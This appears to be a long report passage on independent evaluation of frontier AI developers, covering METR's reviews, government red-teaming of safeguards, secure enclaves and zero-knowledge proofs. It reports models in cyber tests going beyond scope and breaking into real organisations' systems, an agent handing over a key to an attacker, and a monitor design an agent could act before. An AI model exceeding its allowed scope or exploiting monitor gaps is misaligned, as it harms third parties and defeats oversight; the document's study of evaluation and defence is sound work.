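In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI made a similar pledge to embed evaluators. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

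Anthropic acted on its commitment the following month, when it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and it had begun early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

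Anthropic wanted evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it did, and then share their evidence and conclusions with the public. It also said evaluators should be experts in assessing frontier models, hold no equity in the company they assess, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Employee-like access could fix some weaknesses in METR's earlier reviews. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it had to work out which questions to ask, and Anthropic decided how to answer. An evaluator who can search internal documents may find a problem that nobody thought to ask about. For example, if METR had had access to the original survey responses in February, it might have noticed the missing answer months earlier.

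OpenAI's November agreements leave it more control over people and topics than the term "embedded evaluator" might suggest. The two companies' pledges sounded alike, but determining how similar the arrangements are would require comparing their access and publication terms.

### Two reviews of the same risk report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed along with these arrangements. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to the scope and transparency of redactions and to the governance and review of risk reports. However, the policy doesn't seem to set the same terms for every outside review, because METR reviewed two sections of the August report under different conditions.

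Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out the lighter of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had agreed to do the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements and didn't have employee-like access. Anthropic kept its veto but removed nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback, and none affected their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

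METR received far more information when it reviewed the section on automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data, as part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

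This disagreement was more consequential than the one METR had with the February report. In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusions but criticised the evidence. Now it questioned whether Anthropic had correctly applied its own policy. Better access probably helped METR raise this doubt, but the models had also become much more capable, so it might have done so with less information.

The larger assessment took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could publish an estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the previous rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It could also publish that employees using the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR got that number from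 informal polls and interviews, and had warned in May that people may judge AI's effect on their own work poorly.

Anthropic guarded even small details. METR referred to the unreleased models by codenames such as "Model 3" and said it understood that Anthropic used different ones internally. This protects the company because someone who saw an internal codename in a leaked document couldn't easily match it to METR's results.

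The redactions mattered much more here than in the Opus 4.6 review. METR reported that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. But as Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers got one of the report's most alarming conclusions without the reasoning that would help them decide whether to believe it.

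METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. This makes confidential review harder to rely on. Readers lose little by trusting a competent expert's summary of clear evidence, but here another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same material, and the redactions prevent most experts from examining it.

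In his response to METR's findings, reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that within weeks Anthropic planned to share its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing. He said it would also address where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the point on which METR had expressed doubt.

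## Sharing safeguard designs with governments and rival developers

METR's reviewers mostly assessed Anthropic's arguments about risk, while government testers have spent more of their time trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have given these testers unpublished design details. Developers also share some safety information with each other, within the limits of competition law.

### What the government testers received

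On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with CAISI and AISI, the American and British government institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is about Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to stop jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions of these filters before release, on models such as Claude Opus 4. OpenAI described how AISI tested its safeguards against biological misuse and how CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user.

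The table combines the two accounts. The last column is partly inference, because the companies explain the purpose of some items but not others.

| What testers received | Who provided it | What it helped them judge |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions of safeguards | Both | Whether a design had weaknesses that the developer could fix before launch |
| Models with some or all protections removed | Both | How much harm the safeguards had to prevent |
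| Details of the safeguards' architecture | Both | Where further testing would be most useful |
| Detailed content policies | Both | Whether an answer that got through broke the developer's rules |
| Known vulnerabilities and internal safeguard reports | Anthropic | Whether a weakness was new |
| Live classifier scores | Anthropic | How close the filter came to a different decision |
| The written reasoning of the monitor models | OpenAI | Why a monitor missed something |
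| A system with chosen safeguards switched off | OpenAI | How much each safeguard contributed |

Outside partners testing a filter can use the unprotected model to judge how much the filter's misses matter. Missing a question about a pathogen does little damage if the model's answer is useless, but every miss matters if the answer is excellent.

Testers need the content policy to tell whether a filter has failed. When a filter lets through an answer about toxic chemicals, it may have failed, or the developer may have decided that students should be able to get that answer. Anthropic gave its testers the specific requests it prohibits and its criteria for judging answers.

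Most outside testers see only whether a filter blocked a request. With live scores, they can also see whether a blocked request scored well above the blocking threshold or barely above it. Ten blocked requests in a row are much less reassuring if all ten barely crossed the threshold.

Both companies say that deeper access exposed more weaknesses, though neither compared these testers with a similar team that had less access. The institutes have confirmed little beyond the outline. The AI Security Institute reports in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it received non-public tools and safeguard details, and NIST reports the same for CAISI in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Both refer readers to the companies' posts, so public information about the weaknesses comes mainly from the companies that had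 to fix them.

The testers also had advantages that a criminal wouldn't have. OpenAI switched off account bans, so AISI could keep trying after an ordinary user would have lost access. According to OpenAI, by the end of the work, finding an attack that got past every safeguard took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker before the attack was ready, provided OpenAI acted on the warnings in time.

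AISI also helped improve the safeguards it was judging. Its staff met OpenAI's about once a week between May and August 2025, and the two teams repeatedly tested, repaired and retested the safeguards. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. That is probably true, but AISI was partly judging changes it had suggested, and OpenAI is the source for AISI's conclusion.

### Agreements, secrecy laws and publication

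Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American ones in August 2024, before CAISI got its current role and name. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which states how two parties intend to work together and often creates few enforceable duties. The institute would receive major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements. NIST's summary doesn't cover who in government could see confidential material, or whether a company could stop a report.

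In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also made agreements with CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. NIST (2026) says the new agreements support testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across government may take part. Details a developer gives CAISI, a small testing office, may therefore reach other agencies. The National Security Agency, which protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, had already helped with cyber tests in 2024.

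A government can also want a safeguard removed, which is much less of a worry with an evaluator like METR. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Nothing suggests that CAISI has passed on Anthropic's designs for that purpose, but a developer in this position has reason to ask who else will read its designs.

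Secrecy laws also bind officials, whatever the agreement says. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified material. In 2019, the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A filter's design would usually meet that test if the agreement included such an assurance.

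The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a government department, so its staff are subject to British secrecy law. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for civil servants and government contractors to make certain damaging disclosures about subjects such as defence and intelligence. The Act also covers information whose disclosure would probably lead to an offence. This might include a working method of getting past a filter on weapons questions, though a company's filter design isn't automatically covered. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that the government received in confidence, and can also protect commercial interests and national security.

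The UK government has sometimes refused to name the models it tests. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written answer from January in which the minister Kanishka Narayan said the government gives no running commentary on which models it tests because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

The institutes have published more about what models can do than about how safeguards work. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from December 2024, illustrates what they were willing to release. The American institute reported that o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, and warned that the results were preliminary. OpenAI saw the findings before releasing the model. AISI published its results on cybersecurity and software but withheld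 those on biology, and did not explain why in the joint summary.

### A nuclear classifier with secrets on both sides

Anthropic has also built a safeguard with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The safeguard is a classifier meant to distinguish someone trying to develop a nuclear weapon from someone studying reactor physics or nuclear medicine. The people who best know which details are dangerous work at NNSA, but the agency couldn't give Anthropic its classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

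Anthropic describes a process that let them work together anyway:

- NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment.
- NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. It prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see.
- Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
- Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
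- NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and they repeated the cycle.

NNSA got access to the models and the test results, and Anthropic got the warning signs, the example prompts and NNSA's corrections. Because they used artificial prompts, neither had to show the other its most sensitive material.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were therefore missed prompts about nuclear weapons. These misses made up 5.2% of the nuclear weapons prompts and 3.8% of the whole set, which implies that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were about nuclear weapons.

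Few people in real conversations ask an AI model for help with a nuclear weapon, so false alarms matter much more there than in the test, which couldn't measure them precisely. Suppose Anthropic used 300 prompts, of which about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless prompts would still have had about a 45% chance of passing with no false alarms. On 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, the same classifier would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

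Anthropic found false alarms when it deployed the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know it was running. Their prompts were a fair test of whether the classifier works outside the laboratory, but a less useful test of whether it would catch an expert trying to look harmless.

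Each side still had to trust the other on something it couldn't check. Anthropic couldn't tell what NNSA had left off the list, or whether those omissions mattered. NNSA could check the labels on artificial prompts, but not Anthropic's claim that the classifier performs well on real conversations. To check that, NNSA would have needed access to those conversations or a way to test the classifier on them without reading them, such as a secure enclave.

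### What rivals can tell each other

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. It didn't promise to share the list of warning signs, which a rival would probably have to get from NNSA. Anthropic loses little competitive advantage by sharing the approach, because few customers choose a model for its nuclear classifier.

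The Forum has a broader arrangement for information of this kind. In 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in models or safeguards that somebody could exploit;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could help someone cause serious harm on a large scale.

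Sharing most of this reveals little about a developer's design. If a company finds that one type of request gets past its filter for questions about biological weapons, it can describe that type of request to its rivals without revealing its blocking threshold, the filter's running cost or the next model's release date.

A company that finds a gap in its filter may have difficulty deciding when to tell rival developers. If it waits until it has repaired the filter, its rivals' filters may have the same gap for several more weeks, but if it tells them at once, employees at several other companies will know about a gap that is still open. Telling them early is probably better when the repair will take a long time and other developers are likely to have the same problem. The company could limit the warning to the few people at each rival who can test for the gap.

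Competition law affects what else the companies can discuss. In the US, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanges of prices, costs or future plans between competitors can be evidence of such an agreement. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, partly because such information tends to be technical. A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, but Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in 2025.

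These rules suit a warning about hackers trying to steal model weights, but are less clearly suited to a discussion of how strict a filter for biology questions should be. If several developers agreed to use the same threshold, they might prevent a race to weaken their filters, but a regulator could see it as competitors agreeing not to compete on quality. An agreement to delay new models until every developer had a certain safeguard would be riskier still. A developer can reduce the risk by sharing the technical finding and then making its own decision about its products.

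There is little public evidence of how much information the Forum's members exchange, or how often a warning from one company has led another to repair a safeguard. The agreement is sensible, but for a customer or regulator, its existence is weak evidence that developers use it.

### The dispute over who tests first

The institutes' access to models became a political matter in 2026. AISI had started the year in a strong position. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Anthropic's original Mythos model for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the model's announcement.

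On 9 September 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The Next Web reported that comparable American organisations did get access and that Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out (*Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

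A likely reason emerged two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

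The word "declined" may therefore be unfair to Anthropic, which said when it launched Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access. However, nobody has published the request or shown when Anthropic received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. OpenAI had submitted Astra for US review, and the two cases are consistent if that review came before AISI's test.

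The British government avoided criticising Anthropic and argued that AI risks cross national borders. The Next Web quotes Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, calling the decision a "worrying precedent" and saying that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute is powerless if companies can choose whether to give it their models. He is right that the law leaves them this choice, but a British law requiring access would be hard to apply to a model that an American company releases only in America.

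The White House then seems to have reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The same month, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan didn't name all the models, and acknowledged that access to someone else's technology may not be permanent.

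The US government has been more secretive about its tests. An executive order in June 2026 asked developers to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework for these reviews by early August but didn't publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. A customer may therefore be unable to find out whether the government examined a model or what it found.

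A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some of this secrecy. He thinks the science of testing is too new for the government to certify any model as safe, and that the reviews are mainly meant to give the US early warning. He also thinks that what officials learn about offensive cyber abilities would be worth keeping private. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details could help attackers, but argues that the government could withhold those and still publish its criteria and its definition of a covered model.

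The second argument is stronger. The columnist makes a good case for withholding some results, but an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing which models the government reviews. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked for the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite that agreement.

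In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent leader, and it still wasn't publishing research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) adds that critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

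AISI is still publishing results, and on 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits AISI disclosed, including a mistake in its own network that gave the models a better starting position than intended. OpenAI's safeguards were off during the tests, so the results show how capable the models are but not whether the safeguards would have stopped them. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI plans to test other companies' models the same way.

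## Keeping shared material from leaking

Each additional partner that receives details of a developer's controls increases the risk of a leak. An NDA can't undo a leak, so developers also limit what reviewers can take with them, and a few have tried cryptographic methods that let reviewers test something without seeing it.

### Reading rooms and clean teams

The simplest precaution is to let reviewers read material without keeping it. They come to the developer's offices, read on the developer's machines, and may have to let the developer check their notes before they leave. This works well for material too long to memorise, such as source code or thousands of transcripts, but much less well for a short fact, such as a filter's threshold.

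Reading on site also limits how much a reviewer can cover. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's findings, the investigators worked at OpenAI for six days on a case in which agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. To read them all, the investigators would have had to get through nearly 12,000 a day. Reviewers in that position have to sample or search, and may miss whatever they didn't think to look for.

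A developer can also lend reviewers its laptops, as Anthropic has done with METR's embedded team. The developer can then control what software the reviewers use, log which files they open, and cut off access immediately. But it may also be able to see what they search for and guess what they suspect, so reviewers should probably write their conclusions on their own machines.

Competitors planning a merger may need to compare prices and customer lists to decide whether the deal makes sense, but they remain competitors until it closes, and it may never close. They often appoint a "clean team" of outside lawyers, consultants and employees with no role in pricing or sales. The team studies both companies' data and gives managers only its conclusions, such as the likely savings. Brundage and colleagues cite the way companies share secrets with potential acquirers and financial auditors as a precedent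 for AI. They suggest showing some material only to part of an audit team, on site and under a stricter NDA.

Clean teams would suit rival developers particularly well. If one company found a way past its own filter, a few outside engineers could try the same attack on the other companies' filters and tell each company only whether it had the problem. METR is already in a similar position, because its pilot in early 2026 gave it non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Someone who knew how all four monitored their agents could give any of them useful advice, perhaps without meaning to.

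A developer can go further and split the review so that no reviewer sees everything. In the earlier example of a monitor for coding sessions, one reviewer might study the monitor's architecture while another studied what the agents were allowed to do. The first would learn that the monitor reads sessions only after they end, and the second would learn that some agents can release software immediately. Neither would realise that an agent could do damage before the monitor read anything. At least one reviewer probably has to see both halves, and that person becomes an attractive target for anyone trying to steal the material.

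Brundage and colleagues suggest that when information is too sensitive to share at all, an AI model could summarise or analyse it for the auditors. But an automatic summary could easily hide an error, as Anthropic's account of its employee survey did.

### How METR handles other companies' secrets

Whether shared material leaks depends largely on how partners handle it. METR, which published an account of its practices in February 2026, sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to material that only one project's staff may see. At the most restricted level, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may know what it can do, when the tests will happen, and which company made it. METR marks documents and Slack channels with prefixes showing their level, so staff don't have to remember it.

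METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only people working on the evaluation can prompt the model or read its transcripts. They also work on a secret copy of METR's software so that their colleagues can't see any changes they make for that model.

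METR's policy addresses accidental disclosure at length. A meeting's title may appear on the screen outside the room. If an employee says that METR doesn't have access to one model but declines to answer the same question about another, the refusal suggests that METR has access to the second. Staff can also reveal inside knowledge by betting on public prediction markets. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

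The policy also restricts what staff can say about developers. They may say that a company's published safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, but except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping claims such as "no lab currently has anything close" to some ability. This protects the developers but also keeps some well-informed people out of public arguments about them.

### When the recipient is the weak point

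METR had two security incidents within three months of publishing that account. It disclosed both at the end of August and called them near misses (METR, 2026).

In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which held a METR key for using public models. AI had written much of the app on the server, and a flaw in the app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server and got the key by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of model access, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its normal work involves heavy usage and many strange errors, and the key had no spending limit.

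In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. METR learned of the campaign from a tip-off. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly included some sensitive output. METR took the service offline during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually found.

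The attackers had tried that service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or got any non-public data. METR and its security consultants investigated, and there is no independent report on the May incident. Several AI companies saw the post before publication and suggested minor changes. Still, the account is fairly believable, because METR didn't have to tell the public about either incident and parts of the account are embarrassing.

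In both cases, what people had left outside METR's strongest controls mattered more than the controls themselves. A developer couldn't have learned from METR's SOC 2 report whether a researcher would later copy a key onto a personal server. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead and expanded its logging. More worryingly, outsiders alerted METR to both the campaign and the bug in May, so it might have missed a thief who drew less attention.

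Partners can also lose control of the models they are testing. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two partners. One was the UK's AI Security Institute, which had given AI agents internet access during a simulated cyberattack so that they could find tools as a real attacker would. The institute hadn't explicitly told the agents what they could use the internet for, and it had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. It noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

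The other partner, Irregular, had meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration error left it connected to the internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model broke into. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations from, or while interacting with, another company's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes this to a configuration error inside that environment.

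A test environment that lets a model reach the internet may also expose the prompts, passwords and notes stored there, though none of these accounts describes a leak of confidential safeguard designs. The developers are partly responsible because they supplied models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on a test's scope, handles requests for internet access, and sets rules for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests.

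### Committing to a document before showing it

Developers can prevent some leaks by never giving the partner the material. The simplest cryptographic tool for this is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any size, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

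A developer can therefore give a reviewer a document's fingerprint before a review and keep the document itself. This is called a commitment, because the developer can't later swap the document for another without the reviewer noticing. Suppose a monitor flags any session that scores above 0.72, and a reviewer worries that the developer will make it stricter for her test:

1. On 1 March, the developer puts the cut-off and the monitor's instructions in a file, adds a long random number, and sends the reviewer the file's fingerprint.
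2. On 15 March, the reviewer submits her test sessions and records which ones the monitor flags.
3. On 20 March, she reads the file at the developer's offices and calculates its fingerprint herself.

If the fingerprints match, the file hasn't changed since 1 March. They would differ if the developer had lowered the cut-off to 0.65 and edited the file accordingly.

The random number stops people from working out the cut-off by guessing. There are only 101 cut-offs between 0.00 and 1.00 with two decimal places, so anyone who knew the rest of the file could calculate all 101 fingerprints and see which one matched. A 128-bit random number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

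The matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the monitor used the settings in the file. The reviewer could check this on site by looking at the scores of her test sessions. If the monitor flagged a session that scored 0.68, it wasn't using a cut-off of 0.72.

A developer can also commit to a long report and later show only part of it. It takes a fingerprint of each page together with a random number, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until one is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that page 3 of an eight-page report is genuine, the developer needs to show only that page, its random number and three other fingerprints. If a page that had been redacted became public in a lawsuit two years after a review, the public could confirm that it was in the report the developer had committed to.

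Reviewers can also commit to their questions and pass mark before testing, which lets them show later that they didn't change either to get a particular result.

### Running a private test on a private model

Commitments fix what a document contains, but someone still has to read the document or run the test. If a reviewer sends her questions to the developer, the developer might use them in training, deliberately or by accident, and make the next result meaningless. The developer could send her the model's weights instead, but she might leak or lose them, and they are the developer's most valuable secret. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer, can keep both sides' material private. Irregular explains that it isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the cloud company's administrators.

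Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how such a test works:

1. **Attestation.** The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. When the enclave starts, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software it loads and signs the results. The developer and the reviewer each check that the fingerprints match the software they agreed to. They also send a fresh random number for the enclave to include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
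2. **Encrypted input.** The signed report contains a new encryption key. The developer uses it to send the model's weights and the reviewer uses it to send her questions, so only that enclave can read them.
3. **Computation.** The enclave runs the code that both sides approved. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company's staff see only scrambled data.
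4. **Released output.** The enclave sends the agreed result, such as a score, to one or both sides. It then shuts down and destroys the temporary key.

A developer can automate part of this. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design in which a separate server checks the attestation and releases the decryption keys only if the check passes. Anthropic described the work as early and noted that not all AI chips fully supported it.

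The software is harder to deal with than the encryption. Both sides have to approve the code, but the developer may want to hide how it runs its model. Hidden code could copy the reviewer's questions and send them out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues address this by letting the developer hide parts of the code, provided those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains ordinary mathematical operations and nothing that can send data elsewhere.

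### Two pilots on H100 chips

The first practical test took place in 2024, when OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions.

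The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest preparing and approving the work. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher, which a developer would be unlikely to accept for a secret model. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the test had missed the main goal, because neither side had put a real secret into the enclave.

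In 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners piloted evaluations in which the evaluator couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions, according to the pilot's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The auditing nonprofit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unused questions from MLCommons, an industry body that makes AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

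The technical report includes more caveats. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect everything that ran in the enclave or confirm that the code used only approved functions. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every layer of the software to check its fingerprint, and the evaluators relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

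An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the cloud company was also the party that wasn't supposed to see the questions. The pilot shows that two organisations can run a useful test on real secrets, but it is weaker evidence that an enclave would stop a developer determined to cheat. Using another company's cloud and an independent verification service would help.

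Researchers have broken the hardware of earlier enclaves by measuring side effects of its calculations or by interfering with the chips. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* says that the guarantees of another enclave system are subject to known weaknesses in current hardware. Outside reviews don't always examine the hardware. NCC Group's (2025) assessment of Google's Private AI Compute took ten consultants 100 person-days but excluded the confidential computing platform on which the service relies.

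Speed is less of an obstacle. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports that an H100 enclave added less than 1% to the response time of a model with about 32 billion parameters on long inputs. But both evaluation pilots used a single H100, and the largest models need many chips. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' material.

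### What a zero-knowledge proof costs

Enclaves require trust in the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving mathematically that someone did a stated calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. A developer could commit to a model's weights and then prove that this model gave particular answers to a reviewer's questions. The reviewer wouldn't see the weights, but the developer would normally see the questions.

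*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The developer's software, called the prover, rewrites the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers. It must then show that it has a value for every intermediate step and that these values satisfy all the equations. Most of a model's calculations are long sums, and a method called sumcheck can check a sum of about a million terms (2²⁰) in 20 rounds. In each round, the reviewer's software sends a random number and the prover replies with a short polynomial.

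A prover that starts with a false total has to send a wrong polynomial at some stage to stay consistent with that total. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at most at two points. If the reviewer's software picks its random number from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, the chance of picking one of those points is negligible.

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but making one is slow. The prover has to account for every intermediate value and can't easily use the fast, approximate arithmetic that AI chips are built for. Xia and colleagues measured zkLLM, a proof system for language models, on one layer of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Making the proof for a prompt of 2,048 tokens (roughly pieces of words) took 47.8 seconds, 249 times as long as running the layer normally. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25.5 minutes.

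Other recent papers give very different figures. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a Llama 2 model of the same size. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that needed about 44 minutes per token. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers a task closer to an audit, in which the developer proves how well a committed model performs on text the auditor chose. The figures in the table come from different machines and settings, so they are only a rough guide.

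| What the system proved | Time to make the proof | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, one full run | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, 2,048-token prompt | About 25.5 minutes, estimated from one layer | Xia and colleagues |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, one token | About 44 minutes | *DiFR* |
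| A 13-billion-parameter model, 512-token audit question | 131 seconds for the operations covered | *zkLLMPoT* |
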